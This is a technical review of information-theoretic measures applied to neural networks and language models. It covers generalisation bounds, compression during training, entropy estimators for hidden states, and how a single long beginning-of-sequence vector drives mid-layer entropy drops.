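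The theorem assumes that the loss has an upper limit and the training examples are independent draws from one distribution. It also assumes a finite number of possible inputs and functions φ, which is true on a digital computer. Every term is therefore finite, but not necessarily useful. If a layer gives every possible input its own activation vector, I(X;T|Y) equals H(X|Y), which is the same for all such layers and may be thousands of bits.

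Kawaguchi and colleagues extended the bound to binned activations. The extended bound uses the binned information and adds 2C, where C is the largest change in loss that would result from passing the binned activations to the rest of the network. Wide bins lower the information but raise C, so choosing coarse bins is not enough to improve the guarantee. This correction, which earlier information planes lacked, is a good answer to the complaint that bins are arbitrary.

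They also tested whether the quantities in the bound predict the gap. They trained 540 networks on colour photographs, varying the architecture, weight decay, batch size and training sample. To estimate the information, they assumed noise for the analysis. The table shows how strongly several quantities correlated with the gap in loss.

| Quantity | Rank correlation | Linear correlation |
|---|---|---|
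| I(X;T), average over layers | 0.85 | 0.21 |
| I(X;T), lowest of any layer | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Information the whole network has about its training set | 0.54 | 0.29 |
| Sum of the two terms in the bound, lowest of any layer | 0.86 | 0.85 |

Networks with more information tended to have larger generalisation gaps. The sum from the bound was the best predictor by both measures, but its rank correlation was barely higher than that of the average I(X;T).

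An experiment on a small artificial task gave weaker support. Kawaguchi and colleagues trained 216 networks while holding an estimate of I(X;T) nearly constant, and discarded the 36 that fitted their training data poorly. The sum of the two terms had a correlation of 0.41 with the gap when they rescaled the second term to match the average size of the first. The theorem uses the unscaled sum, which had a correlation of 0.02.

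These positive results are compatible with the mixed results of Nothnagel and Geiger, who measured accuracy on held-out data rather than the generalisation gap. A network that has learned almost nothing performs equally badly on training data and new data, so its gap is small even though its accuracy is low. Compression could therefore be associated with small gaps in all networks and also with poor accuracy in those that underfit.

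### Bounds, correlations and causes

The bound implies that the generalisation gap must be small if some layer of a network contains little superfluous information and the function up to that layer contains little information about the training set. This condition is sufficient but not necessary. A network can still generalise well when the bound is too large to be useful, and Kawaguchi and colleagues say that controlling the information bottleneck is "not the only or necessary way" to control generalisation error. The theorem also does not imply that ordinary training produces compression, or that compression explains why networks in practice have small gaps.

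The correlations cannot settle this either, because the 540 networks differed in weight decay, batch size and architecture, and any of these may change the gap and the information separately. A causal test would change the amount of compression and keep everything else as similar as possible.

Few experiments come close to that. In the comparison by Goldfeld and colleagues, a penalty that kept the weights nearly orthonormal prevented compression and did not reduce accuracy. Kawaguchi and colleagues trained a further 216 small networks, measured their information with bins, and added an explicit penalty on information to the training objective. With the penalty, measured compression became a worse predictor of the generalisation gap. If compression made networks generalise, it should have remained as good a predictor when the training objective targeted it directly. Both experiments used small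 networks, and both interventions may have had other effects, so the results are evidence against a strong causal claim but do not rule out a weaker one.

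## Measuring language models by discretising hidden states

Binning every neuron separately does not work for a large language model. Each hidden state of OLMo2 32B contains 5,120 numbers, so the entropy estimate would equal log N. Analysts instead assign each hidden state to one of a limited set of codes and compute entropy and mutual information from the code frequencies. The results describe the codes, which may omit differences that the model uses.

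### Soft assignment to random directions

Conklin and colleagues took their estimator from Conklin's doctoral thesis, *Information Structure in Mappings* (2025). For each layer it works as follows:

1. Draw 100 random directions in the layer's space.
2. Divide each hidden state by its length, so that only its direction remains.
3. Compute the cosine of the angle between the hidden state and each of the 100 directions, divide by a constant ε, and apply softmax, which turns the 100 results into probabilities.
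4. Average these probabilities over all token positions and compute the entropy of the average.

To find the information about a label X, such as the current token, the analyst repeats step 4 for the positions with each value of X:

I(X;C) = H(C) − Σ p(x) H(C|X = x)

Here C is the code, which is one of the 100 directions, drawn at random with the probabilities from step 3. The random draw plays the same role as noise assumed for the analysis. Conklin and colleagues divide the result by log 100 and average it over layers, which gives a value between 0 and 1. The highest value they found for single tokens in any finished model was 0.15, which is about 1 bit because 100 codes can carry at most 6.64 bits.

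The constant ε controls how sharply the method separates hidden states. In d dimensions, the cosine between a hidden state and a random direction has a standard deviation of 1/√d. Conklin and colleagues set ε to about 1/√(2d ln 100), so that one standard deviation divided by ε is about √(2 ln 100), or 3.03, whatever the model's width. A direction whose cosine is one standard deviation higher gets about 21 times the probability, and most of the probability goes to a few directions.

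The method discards the length of the hidden state, which some research suggests mostly reflects word frequency. It also discards most fine detail, because 100 directions cover only a small part of a 5,120-dimensional space. Large differences between hidden states are still detectable, since they usually change many of the cosines.

### Input, target and context

In this study, X is the text up to and including the current token, and Y is the text that follows. Y includes more than the next token because later positions use the current hidden state, so errors in predicting later tokens also affect that state during training.

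Most long contexts occur only once, so their conditional entropies cannot be estimated. Conklin and colleagues therefore shorten both labels. At the token level, X is the current token and Y is the next one. At the bigram, trigram and quadgram levels, each label is two, three or four tokens long. The hidden state comes from a single position at every level. Their main sample is 10,000 passages of up to 512 tokens from C4, a large collection of web text, which gives at most about 5.1 million positions.

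### The path during training

After the early rise in information about Y in OLMo2 7B, information about X began to fall at about the time the prediction error started to level off, and it kept falling for most of training. During this second phase, information about Y held steady at the token level but fell along with information about X at the trigram and quadgram levels. Conklin and colleagues suggest that preceding and following phrases are too alike for a model to compress one without the other.

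The 32-billion-parameter model followed a similar path. The 1-billion-parameter model completed the first phase but then oscillated and drifted slowly away from the supposed optimum. Conklin and colleagues infer that a model needs a certain size to compress data of a given complexity. SmolLM2 1.7B, from a family of small models, fits this pattern, but the Pythia family reverses it. Pythia's 1.4-billion-parameter model compressed, while its 6.9-billion-parameter model was still expanding late in training. Conklin and colleagues attribute this to Pythia's much smaller training set, about 300 billion tokens against 4 trillion for OLMo2 1B. This explanation is plausible, but it means that size alone does not predict whether a model compresses.

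### The claim of near-optimal compression

Conklin and colleagues measure how close a model is to the information bottleneck optimum with the ratio I(Y;C)/I(X;C), which they call optimality. A ratio of 1 means that the model's representation holds as much information about the following text as about the preceding text. In 75 fully trained models, the ratio was close to 1.

They acknowledge in a footnote that that line is not the true optimum. When X only partly determines Y, the best achievable curve can lie well below it. For example, if X is a fair coin flip and Y agrees with it 90% of the time, no representation of X can have a ratio above (2 × 0.9 − 1)², or 0.64. They could compute the best achievable curve only for vocabularies of up to 50,000 tokens.

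The data processing inequality makes the line an upper limit only if the hidden state depends only on X. Shortening the labels to single tokens also breaks this condition, because the hidden state depends on earlier tokens too. Suppose each text alternates between two tokens, each chosen by a coin toss, as in *abab* or *aaaa*. The next token then always matches the previous one and is independent of the current one. A layer that encodes only the predicted next token has 1 bit of information about Y and none about X, so the ratio has no upper limit.

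Long labels also push the ratio towards 1, whatever the model has learned. If every quadgram in the sample occurred only once, each conditional entropy would be estimated from a single hidden state. The average would then be the same for X and Y, and the ratio would be exactly 1, even in a network with random weights. This is an extreme case of the upward bias caused by scarce samples. In the study, the ratio rose as the labels grew longer, and some quadgram estimates crossed the line. Conklin and colleagues attribute the crossings to sparse data but interpret the general rise as better compression of context.

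They consider the estimates for one to three tokens reliable because these begin to converge by 5,000 passages. A more direct check would be to shuffle the labels or measure an untrained network, but they report neither. The token-level results are least exposed to this bias, which makes them the best evidence for the two phases. The evidence that models approach the optimum is much weaker.

### Checks on the path

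One check concerns word frequency. A few tokens are very common and most are rare, so the common ones dominate the expectation Σ p(x) H(C|X = x). Conklin and colleagues repeated the analysis with a plain mean, which gives every label equal weight:

(1/number of labels) × Σ [H(C) − H(C|X = x)]

Suppose three tokens make up 80%, 10% and 10% of a text, and each has its own set of codes, with entropies of 3.5, 1 and 1 bits. The overall entropy is 3.92 bits and the expected conditional entropy is 3 bits, so the mutual information is 0.92 bits, the full entropy of the tokens. Subtracting the plain mean of the three entropies instead gives 2.09 bits, more than the tokens contain. This result is therefore not mutual information, and the bottleneck limit does not apply to it. The plain mean also gives most of the weight to rare tokens, for which the entropy estimates are worst.

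Both versions showed expansion followed by compression, so the pattern does not depend only on the most common words. It also appeared with 50 directions instead of 100, and with two other datasets, Tulu (instructions and responses) and MMLU (exam questions). These checks test the choice of settings, but they don't show whether a change in geometry caused the fall.

A change of scale cannot have caused the fall in measured information, because the method removes each hidden state's length, but a shift could have. If training adds a large common component to all hidden states, their codes become more alike and the measured information falls. For example, the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) are at right angles, but adding (10, 10) to both gives (11, 10) and (10, 11), which are only about 5 degrees apart. The difference between the two vectors is unchanged, and a later layer could subtract the constant.

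A shift of this kind would tend to lower the information about both X and Y. It could explain the trigram and quadgram paths, but it can't by itself explain the token-level path, where only the information about X fell. For that to happen, hidden states with the same next token must stay close together while those with different current tokens become harder to tell apart. This clustering makes sense in a model that learns to predict the next token. It doesn't mean that the model has lost the information about the current token, because by Nikolaou and colleagues' theorem the exact hidden state almost surely still identifies it.

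Other measures also suggest that the geometry of hidden states changes in stages during training. Li, Agrawal and colleagues, in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, measured how many directions the hidden states occupy and found three phases in OLMo and Pythia models. *Memorization-Compression Cycles Improve Generalization* uses matrix-based entropy and reports repeated cycles of memorisation and compression rather than one long compression phase. These results make it less likely that every method would find the same two-phase path, though they don't contradict Conklin and colleagues, since the measures differ.

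As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published an independent replication or detailed critique of the study. *Reward-Weighted Preference Optimization for Selective Combinatorial Optimization Problems* (2026) uses the same estimator on networks that solve optimisation problems. This shows that the method is easy to reuse, but it does not test the findings about language models.

### The link to benchmark scores

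Conklin and colleagues compared token-level measurements of 47 finished models with their average scores on six benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and instruction following.

| Quantity measured on web text | Rank correlation with average score | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Information about the current token | −0.38 | 0.006 |
| Information about the next token | 0.08 | 0.575 |
| Ratio of next-token to current-token information | 0.52 | below 0.001 |

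The ratio predicted scores for mathematics, reasoning and factual knowledge, but not for instruction following, where the correlation was 0.07. Information about which responses people prefer did predict instruction following, with a correlation of 0.39. This preference information was higher in Llama models after post-training, the stage that teaches a model to follow instructions, but did not increase consistently in earlier Gemma models.

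The measurements used general web text, so similarity to the benchmark questions is unlikely to explain the correlations. Conklin and colleagues also computed correlations that adjust for the number of parameters. However, the 47 models come from only six families, and models in the same family share much of their design and training data. Because the models are not independent, the p-values probably overstate the evidence. Conklin and colleagues propose using the ratio to decide when to stop training or which checkpoint to keep, but they have not yet tested either use.

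### Binary codes with thousands of units

A binary autoencoder uses thousands of on-off units instead of the soft-assignment method's 100 codes. In *Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, Cho, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to turn each 2,048-number hidden state of Llama 3.2-1B into 8,192 binary values and then reconstruct the original. The training objective penalises reconstruction error, the entropy of each unit and correlations between units. The researchers then added up the entropies of the individual units.

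They applied this to 262,144 sentences from the Pile, another large text collection, and trained a separate autoencoder for each layer and token position they studied. The estimated entropy rose with the number of preceding tokens and then levelled off. It was higher in deeper layers but always stayed below 700 bits.

A plug-in estimate of the joint entropy from 262,144 (2¹⁸) samples could not exceed 18 bits. The sum of the units' entropies can reach hundreds of bits because it treats the units as independent. Its sampling bias across all 8,192 units is about 0.02 bits, but the sum is only an upper limit on the joint entropy. Removing correlations between pairs does not make the units independent. If two units are fair coin tosses and a third is on when they differ, no pair is correlated, yet the joint entropy is 2 bits and the individual entropies sum to 3 bits.

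Cho and colleagues tested the method on artificial vectors made by adding a random subset of r fixed directions, which gives an entropy of r bits. The estimates matched r for values up to 512. Their printed entropy formula leaves out the term for units that are off, which would halve the entropy of a unit that is on half the time, so the match suggests that the calculation included it. The test suits the method unusually well, because the vectors really are sums of independent on-off parts. A second test used hidden states from random sequences of two tokens. Cho and colleagues regard it as a supplement, since it provides only an upper limit on the entropy.

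The scale of the hidden states could explain part of the rise with depth. The weight on the entropy penalty is the same in every layer, and the paper reports no rescaling of the hidden states. If a layer's activations double, describing them with the same relative accuracy produces twice the error, so the autoencoder has more reason to use extra bits. In a related experiment, the reconstruction error was about 0.004 at layer 5 and 0.04 at layer 14, so the codes do not describe all layers equally accurately.

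Cho and colleagues interpret the levelling off as a fixed bandwidth, beyond which a layer discards or distorts information about earlier tokens. The limit may instead come from the autoencoder, which ignores differences too small to be worth encoding. The same doubt applies to their experiment with film reviews. When they added more worked examples, the entropy at the prompt's last token fell, and they concluded that learning from examples in a prompt removes information. The hidden states may simply have clustered more tightly once the examples made the task clear.

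### Learned codes in a study of planning

*Internal Planning in Language Models* measures how much information a model's processing of a prompt carries about tokens it has yet to generate. The method trains an encoder to summarise a block of hidden states as one vector, replaces that vector with the nearest entry, or code, in a learned codebook, and trains a decoder to reconstruct the block from that code. Counting how often pairs of codes occur together then gives an estimate of their mutual information. In the main experiments, 256 codes describe the whole prompt and 64 describe the final hidden state for each generated token, so the mutual information cannot exceed 6 bits.

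The study used small transformers trained on artificial tasks. When the model continued sentences from an artificial grammar, the information fell to about a fifth of its initial value by ten tokens ahead. When it had to find a path through a graph, the information stayed high for later steps. On short paths, the prompt's code contained more information about the second intermediate node than about the first, as one might expect if the model works backwards from the goal.

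Each graph also had a second correct path, which the model did not choose, and a decoy that did not reach the goal. The table shows how many times more information the prompt's code contained about the unused correct path than about the decoy. Some models learned to predict only the next token, and others learned to predict several tokens at once.

| Training objective | Short paths: ratio | Short paths: accuracy | Long paths: ratio | Long paths: accuracy |
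|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next token | 7.60 | 92% | 1.45 | 60% |
| Several tokens | 6.29 | 88% | 1.82 | 85% |

All the ratios exceed 1, so the prompt's hidden states distinguish unused correct paths from decoys. But the model could merely mark every node that leads to the goal, without weighing the alternatives against each other. The ratios for short and long paths aren't directly comparable, because the study encoded each short path as a whole but averaged over individual nodes for the long ones.

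The codes discard much of the detail in the hidden states. For short paths, the typical error in reconstructing the prompt's hidden states was 75% of their size, which leaves more than half of their squared length unexplained. The study therefore makes only relative comparisons. In tests with known mutual information, the codes ranked the cases correctly at every codebook size, even when unrelated texts shared a label.

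With only 16,384 possible pairs of codes, a million samples would keep the sampling bias near 0.01 bits. The study doesn't state its sample size, but millions of sequences were available. It gives the bias with the wrong sign, so its correction would increase the error, though only slightly with a million or more samples.

The method normalises the hidden states before encoding them, which reduces the influence of scale, but clustering could still affect the curves. If the final hidden states at some position fall into fewer codes, their entropy is lower, which limits their mutual information with the prompt. The study divides each value by the largest in the comparison, but dividing it by the entropy of the codes at that position would help to distinguish weaker dependence from less varied codes.

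A further experiment, on ordinary web text, contains a more serious error. It is meant to measure how much the preceding 15 positions add to the last position's information about the next token. But the formula takes the information from all 16 positions and subtracts the information from the 15 earlier ones instead of the information from the last one, so it measures what the last position adds to the others. The reported value of about 0.3 therefore does not support the conclusion that most of the information comes from the last position.

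### Expert selections as ready-made codes

Some models produce discrete codes as part of their normal operation. In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer contains many small subnetworks, called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token. *Expert Selections in MoE Models Reveal (Almost) as Much as Text* (Nuriyev and Kulp, 2026) studied gpt-oss-20b, which selects four of 32 experts in each of its 24 layers. There are 35,960 possible sets per layer, so each token's selections can carry at most 15.1 bits per layer and 363 bits across all layers.

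The plug-in entropies of the 24 layers added up to 206 bits per token, an average of 8.6 bits per layer. The true joint entropy must be lower, since selections in different layers are related. A token's identity accounts for at most 17.6 of the 206 bits, because the model has a vocabulary of 201,088 tokens. The rest reflects context and repetition between layers.

Nuriyev and Kulp collected selections for 100 million tokens. If they used all of them, the bias in each layer's entropy is below 0.001 bits. Mutual information between two layers is harder to estimate, because there are about 1.3 billion possible pairs of sets, 13 times the number of tokens. The problem is probably smaller in practice, because two layers with 8.6 bits of entropy each have a joint entropy of at most 17.2 bits, equivalent to about 150,000 equally likely pairs. They use these estimates mainly to compare layers qualitatively.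 Layers 1 to 7 shared a lot of information with each other, while layers around the 11th shared less with both earlier and later ones.

This design is the least vulnerable to geometric artefacts. Multiplying all the router's scores by the same positive number doesn't change which four are highest, and clustering changes the codes only when it changes which experts process a token. But the selection is only a partial description of a layer, because it omits how much weight each chosen expert receives, and two tokens sent to the same experts can have very different hidden states, which the residual connection carries to the next layer.

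## Matrix-based entropy across the layers of a language model

Analysts compute matrix-based entropy from the similarities between activation vectors, so they don't need codes or bins. In many language models, this entropy falls sharply in the middle layers. Most of the fall comes from a single token whose vector becomes extremely long, although researchers first interpreted it as the model filtering out information.

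### From similarities to an entropy

The calculation has five steps:

1. Put the N activation vectors in the rows of a matrix Z. For a language model, these are usually the hidden states of the N tokens in one prompt at one layer.
2. Form the similarity matrix K = ZZᵀ. Its entry in row i and column j is the dot product of vectors i and j, so its diagonal contains the vectors' squared lengths.
3. Divide K by its trace, the sum of the diagonal, which is the total squared length of all the vectors.
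4. Find the eigenvalues λ₁, λ₂, … of the result. None is negative, and they add up to 1.
5. Treat the eigenvalues as probabilities and compute their entropy:

S = Σ λᵢ log₂(1/λᵢ)

Each eigenvalue is the share of the total squared length that lies along one of a set of perpendicular directions. S is low when a few directions account for most of the squared length and high when many directions account for similar shares. For two vectors of length 1 with cosine similarity c, the eigenvalues are (1 + c)/2 and (1 − c)/2. S is 1 bit if the vectors are perpendicular, 0.29 bits if c = 0.9, and zero if they are identical.

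Shannon entropy depends only on how often each state occurs, not on where the states lie. Matrix-based entropy, S, equals the plug-in estimate of Shannon entropy in the special case where the distinct states are perpendicular vectors of equal length, because the eigenvalues are then the frequencies of the states. In other cases the two measures can differ widely. Two opposite vectors (c = −1) are as far apart as their lengths allow, but they lie on one line, so S is zero while the Shannon entropy is 1 bit. A single neuron that gives four inputs the activations 1, 2, 3 and 4 has a Shannon entropy of 2 bits and a matrix-based entropy of zero.

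S stays finite because the number of non-zero eigenvalues of K is at most the smaller of N and the number of neurons d, so S cannot exceed the logarithm of that number. S needs no bins because the formula already discounts fine detail. Two nearly identical vectors produce one large eigenvalue and one tiny one, and the tiny one adds almost nothing to S. Rotating all the vectors or multiplying them all by the same number leaves S unchanged, but lengthening a single vector or adding a constant to all of them changes it.

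### An earlier use for information planes

Wickstrøm, Løkse and colleagues (2019), in *Information Plane Analysis of Deep Neural Networks*, applied a version of this measure to image classifiers. They replaced the dot product with a Gaussian kernel, exp(−r²/σ²), where r is the distance between two vectors and σ is the kernel width. Every vector then has a similarity of 1 with itself, so all vectors have equal weight whatever their length. For mutual information they used

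I(X;T) = S(X) + S(T) − S(X,T)

For the joint term, they multiplied the two similarity matrices entry by entry, so two samples count as similar only if both their inputs and their activations are similar.

This method doesn't use bins, but it still requires a choice of scale, set by the kernel width. For each hidden layer, Wickstrøm and colleagues chose the width that made the layer's similarity matrix agree best with the similarity matrix of the labels. This adapts the width to the layer's scale, but it favours widths that make the classes visible. They also computed each estimate from a batch of 100 samples, which limits every entropy to at most 6.64 bits.

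On handwritten digits, small fully connected networks showed a fitting phase and then a compression phase with both ReLU and tanh. Wickstrøm and colleagues then measured VGG16, a much larger image classifier, on the colour photographs of CIFAR-10. Several layers fitted and then compressed on the training images, but only the output layer visibly compressed on the test images. If training of the small ReLU network had stopped soon after validation accuracy levelled off, several layers would not yet have compressed. They therefore suggested that compression may be linked to overfitting, which is the reverse of the 2017 claim.

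### The fall in the middle layers

In *Layer by Layer*, Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) applied the measure to language models, using the plain dot product without rescaling the vectors. They computed a prompt entropy from the token vectors within one prompt and a dataset entropy from the average vectors of many prompts. They compared three main designs. Pythia and Llama 3 are decoder-only transformers, in which each position receives information only from itself and earlier positions. BERT lets every position use the whole text, and Mamba processes text with a recurrent state instead of attention.

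On Wikipedia text, Pythia's prompt entropy dipped strongly in the middle layers. BERT's stayed high throughout, and Mamba's curve was flatter than Pythia's. Among Pythia models with 14 million to 1 billion parameters, the dip was deeper in larger models, and it deepened during training. An image model trained to predict the next patch had a similar dip, while four image transformers with other training objectives did not. Skean and colleagues concluded that predicting a sequence step by step creates an information bottleneck in the middle layers.

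They also tested each layer's vectors on 32 tasks from the Massive Text Embedding Benchmark (MTEB), which include classifying texts, grouping them and judging their similarity. On nearly every task, an intermediate layer did better than the last layer. The average gain was between 2% and 16%, and the best layer was often near the middle.

All seven measures compared with the performance of Pythia 410M's layers were strongly related to it. The strongest were curvature, which is the average angle between successive token-to-token steps, and two measures of whether slightly corrupted copies of a prompt get matching vectors (InfoNCE and DiME). In BERT, the strongest were dataset entropy and another corruption-based measure, LiDAR, so the ranking doesn't carry over from one model to another. The comparison also has a confounder, because any quantity that dips or peaks at mid-depth will correlate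 with scores that peak there, even if the two are otherwise unrelated.

Skean and colleagues' theoretical reason for linking the measure to information is the bound I(X;Z) ≤ H(Z), where they interpret H(Z) as dataset entropy. The bound holds for Shannon entropy but not for matrix-based entropy. The neuron with activations 1, 2, 3 and 4 is a counterexample.

### One very long vector

Suppose a prompt has 100 tokens whose vectors are perpendicular and of length 1. Each direction accounts for 1% of the total squared length, so the entropy is log₂ 100, or 6.64 bits. Lengthening one vector while leaving the other 99 unchanged lowers the entropy, because that vector's direction then accounts for a larger share of the total.

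| Length of the one vector | Its share of the squared length | Entropy, bits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 6.64 |
| 10 | 50.3% | 4.30 |
| 100 | 99.0% | 0.14 |
| 1,000 | 99.99% | 0.002 |

When the vector's length is 100, its squared length is 10,000 out of a total of 10,099. The entropy has fallen by 98%, although the other 99 tokens are as easy to tell apart as before.

Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, showed that much the same thing happens in real models. The long vector usually belongs to the beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token, which marks the start of the text. A few of the vector's components become enormous in the early layers, an effect called a massive activation. LeCun and Shwartz-Ziv worked on both this paper and the earlier *Layer by Layer*, which left the cause of the fall to future research.

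Their theorem generalises the example to vectors that are not perpendicular. Let M be the squared length of the BOS vector and R the total squared length of the others. Let a be the share of R that lies along the BOS vector's direction. The first eigenvalue is the largest share of squared length that any single direction can hold. The BOS direction holds M + aR, so

λ₁ ≥ (M + aR)/(M + R)

If M is much larger than R, λ₁ is close to 1 and the entropy must be close to zero. In the middle layers of Pythia 410M, the upper bound on entropy from this inequality almost matched the measured value. The term aR was small there, so the length of the BOS vector explained nearly all of the fall in entropy.

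Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues measured six models, from Pythia 410M to LLaMA3 8B, on about 7,500 school maths problems. The length of the BOS vector grew by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 at the layers where entropy fell below 0.5 bits. Across models, layer-to-layer changes in this length and in entropy had a correlation of −0.9. In each model, the jump occurred at the same layer whatever the prompt, and in Pythia it appeared by about training step 1,000 of 143,000. Single-prompt tests on models of up to 120 billion parameters showed a similar pattern.

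Entropy rises again in late layers because the other tokens' vectors grow until the BOS vector is less than ten times as long as they are. Gemma 7B reaches the same imbalance differently, because its BOS vector is long from the start and the other vectors shrink.

To test causation, the researchers removed the contribution that one component, the MLP, makes to the BOS vector at the layers where the massive activation forms. In LLaMA3 8B, a single removal at the first layer kept the BOS vector within twice the length of the others. Entropy stayed at 0.4 to 0.5 bits instead of dropping to 0.02. Pythia 410M and Qwen2 7B build up the activation in several stages. Removing one stage weakened the fall, and removing all of them eliminated it. (The study gives these values in bits but labels its plots as normalised entropy, so they may be fractions of the maximum.)

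The same intervention affected attention sinks, which are tokens that receive a large share of attention regardless of their meaning. Between 85% and 100% of LLaMA3 8B's attention heads normally used the BOS token as a sink, and none did after the removal. The intervention affected sinks less consistently than entropy, since in some models the sinks persisted when the fall in entropy disappeared. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, 2026) separated the two effects by changing how the model normalises its vectors, and concluded that they occur together largely because of that design choice.

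Skean and colleagues found in *Layer by Layer* that entropy dropped markedly only after the residual connections, and they took this as a sign that those connections filter information. The long-vector account can also explain the drop, because residual connections would carry a long BOS vector forward from layer to layer.

In a decoder-only model, the first position receives no information from later positions. If every prompt opens with the same marker, that marker determines the layer's entropy even though its vector at that layer is identical in every prompt and carries no information about the text.

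### Which normalisations remove the effect

Whether a correction works depends on the cause of the low entropy. The table compares the long vector with another cause, a large component shared by all tokens. In the second case, the 100 vectors start perpendicular to each other with length 1, and the same vector, which has length 10 and is perpendicular to all of them, is added to each. Both changes happen to give an entropy of 0.14 bits.

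| Treatment before computing the entropy | One vector 100 times longer, bits | Shared component of length 10, bits |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Divide all vectors by one number | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Subtract the mean vector | 0.14 | 6.63 |
| Scale each vector to length 1 | 6.64 | 0.14 |
| Leave out the longest vector | 6.63 | 0.14 |
| Scale each vector to length 1, then subtract the mean | 6.63 | 6.63 |

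Dividing by the trace, which is part of the definition, doesn't affect either problem because it scales all vectors by the same factor. The last treatment scales the vectors before subtracting the mean because subtracting the mean first would give every other token a component along the long vector's direction, which scaling would preserve.

Measurements on a real model agree with the table. *When Rank Rises as LLMs Degrade* (2026) reports an effective rank (the exponential of the entropy) of only 1.06 out of a possible 1,024 in an intermediate layer of a healthy model, even after the mean was subtracted. Scaling each token's vector to the same root-mean-square size raised the effective rank to 308.96 and the entropy from 0.08 to 8.27 bits.

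A related statistic, RankMe, uses the singular values of Z without squaring them, which makes it much less sensitive to one dominant direction. In the 100-token example, this gives 4.30 bits instead of 0.14. Studies that use the two statistics are therefore not directly comparable. (*Layer by Layer* contains a theorem that gets their order wrong. The effective rank based on unsquared values is never smaller than the exponential of matrix-based entropy, because squaring makes uneven shares more uneven.)

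Scaling each vector also brings the measurement closer to what the model uses, because in most current transformers each layer rescales every token's vector before processing it. The raw length of the BOS vector therefore has little direct effect on the next computation. Code-based entropies that use only the direction of each hidden state also avoid the long-vector problem. *Diff-eRank* (2024), a rank-based metric for evaluating language models, uses normalised vectors too.

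The size of the imbalance varies between models. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) reports that the first token's vector in standard GPT-2 models is nearly ten times as long as the others. Removing the normalisation layers from GPT-2 Medium kept that vector's length between about 300 and 500, instead of letting it rise to 3,600. A difference in raw entropy between two designs may therefore mostly reflect the lengths of their first tokens' vectors.

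*Variable-Width Transformers* (2026) describes near-zero entropy in the middle layers of a standard model as a collapse of the token representations into a low-rank subspace. Its alternative model, with narrower middle layers, keeps a higher entropy. The entropy may be higher because the longest token vector is shorter, or because the other vectors are more varied. Repeating the measurement with all vectors scaled to the same length would distinguish these explanations.

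### Low entropy and meaning

If compression made representations more meaningful, the layers with the lowest entropy should be best at recognising paraphrases. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* tests this with triplets of sentences. In one triplet, the first sentence says that a motorcycle is parked inside a building, the second says the same in different words, and the third changes "inside" to "outside". A layer succeeds if its representations of the two paraphrases are closer to each other than either is to the third sentence. The test covered Llama 3.2, Gemma 3 and two models trained to produce sentence vectors, and used about 4,750 such triplets and a larger set built from factual statements.

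Failures were most common at 40% to 60% of the network's depth, where entropy was lowest or had just begun to rise. A linear classifier was also least accurate at identifying the current token there. Scores for text classification, retrieval and similarity dipped in the same region, while reranking scores stayed flat and clustering scores mostly rose with depth. Sentences with different meanings separated cleanly only in later layers, after entropy had begun to rise.

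These results conflict with *Layer by Layer* and with Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues, who found the best scores on embedding tasks at 25% to 75% depth. The studies used different models, and the lexicality study took the last token's vector instead of the average for its two embedding models. If the average includes the BOS token, that token's vector can dominate it in the middle layers. This could lower some models' middle-layer scores, but it wouldn't explain why scores from last-token vectors also stagnated there.

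KaLM, an embedding model that lets every position use the whole text, lost performance at mid-depth even though its entropy was roughly constant across layers, which suggests that entropy is not the cause of the dip. The intervention on the BOS vector could have tested this more directly, but Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues measured its effect on entropy, attention and vector lengths, not on embedding tasks. They also found that next-word prediction kept improving to the last layer, so a layer that is good for classifying text is not necessarily good for generating it.

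### Choosing layers by their entropy

One practical test of matrix-based entropy uses speculative decoding, a way to speed up text generation. A small draft model proposes several tokens, and the large model checks them in one pass and accepts those consistent with its own predictions. In EAGLE3, a speculative decoding method, the draft model receives hidden states from three layers of the large model. A fixed rule picks one layer near the start, one in the middle and one near the end. Goel, Agrawal and colleagues (2026), in *Surfing the Activation Wave*, instead searched for the three layers whose combined hidden states have the highest matrix-based entropy.

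The table gives the average number of tokens accepted per pass, with 30 proposed tokens and no randomness in the choice of words.

| Layers given to the draft model | Qwen3-4B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Last layer only | 4.00 | 4.40 |
| One layer chosen by entropy | 4.24 | 4.58 |
| Three layers, fixed rule | 4.20 | 4.64 |
| Three layers chosen by entropy | 4.29 | 4.59 |

Across four settings, choosing three layers by entropy beat the fixed rule by 1.6% to 2.2% for Qwen3-4B, but was about 1% worse on average for Llama-3.1-8B. In both models the chosen layers had clearly higher entropy than the fixed ones, so sets with higher entropy were not reliably more useful.

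Goel and colleagues attribute the difference to Llama's layers being more alike, which leaves less to gain from choosing among them. They also could not choose a single layer by entropy alone. Llama's first layer scored high, so they required the chosen layer to come after the middle of the network.

As a control, they gave Qwen3-4B's draft model a set of layers with low entropy (the first two and the last). In their figures, this set did slightly better than the last layer alone in all four settings (4.04 accepted tokens against 4.00 in the setting above), although they describe its results as consistently the lowest. The last layer has an entropy of only 0.04, against 0.47 for the best single layer, but it belongs to the best set of three, so a layer with low entropy can still add something useful to others.

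Their calculation does not normalize vector lengths, so long vectors may have influenced the ranking of layers. They also averaged the hidden states from 200 conversations into just 32 vectors per layer before computing the entropy, and this averaging removes much of the variation between texts. Under these conditions, entropy is a way to shortlist layers with little compute, but choosing between them still requires comparing the draft model's performance.

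### What low entropy allows one to conclude

When the entropy is low, one direction must account for most of the total squared length. S is an average of the terms log₂(1/λᵢ), so it is at least as large as the smallest term, log₂(1/λ₁). The largest share, λ₁, is therefore at least 2 to the power −S. If the entropy is 0.5 bits, that direction accounts for at least 71% of the squared length, and if it is 0.02 bits, at least 98.6%.

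Comparing λ₁ with the longest vector's share of the total squared length shows whether one token is responsible for the low entropy. If the two are nearly equal, the low entropy reflects that token and gives almost no information about the others. If entropy stays low after scaling every vector to length 1, the tokens' vectors point in similar directions or along the same line. If it also stays low after subtracting the mean, their differences from the mean are concentrated in a few directions.

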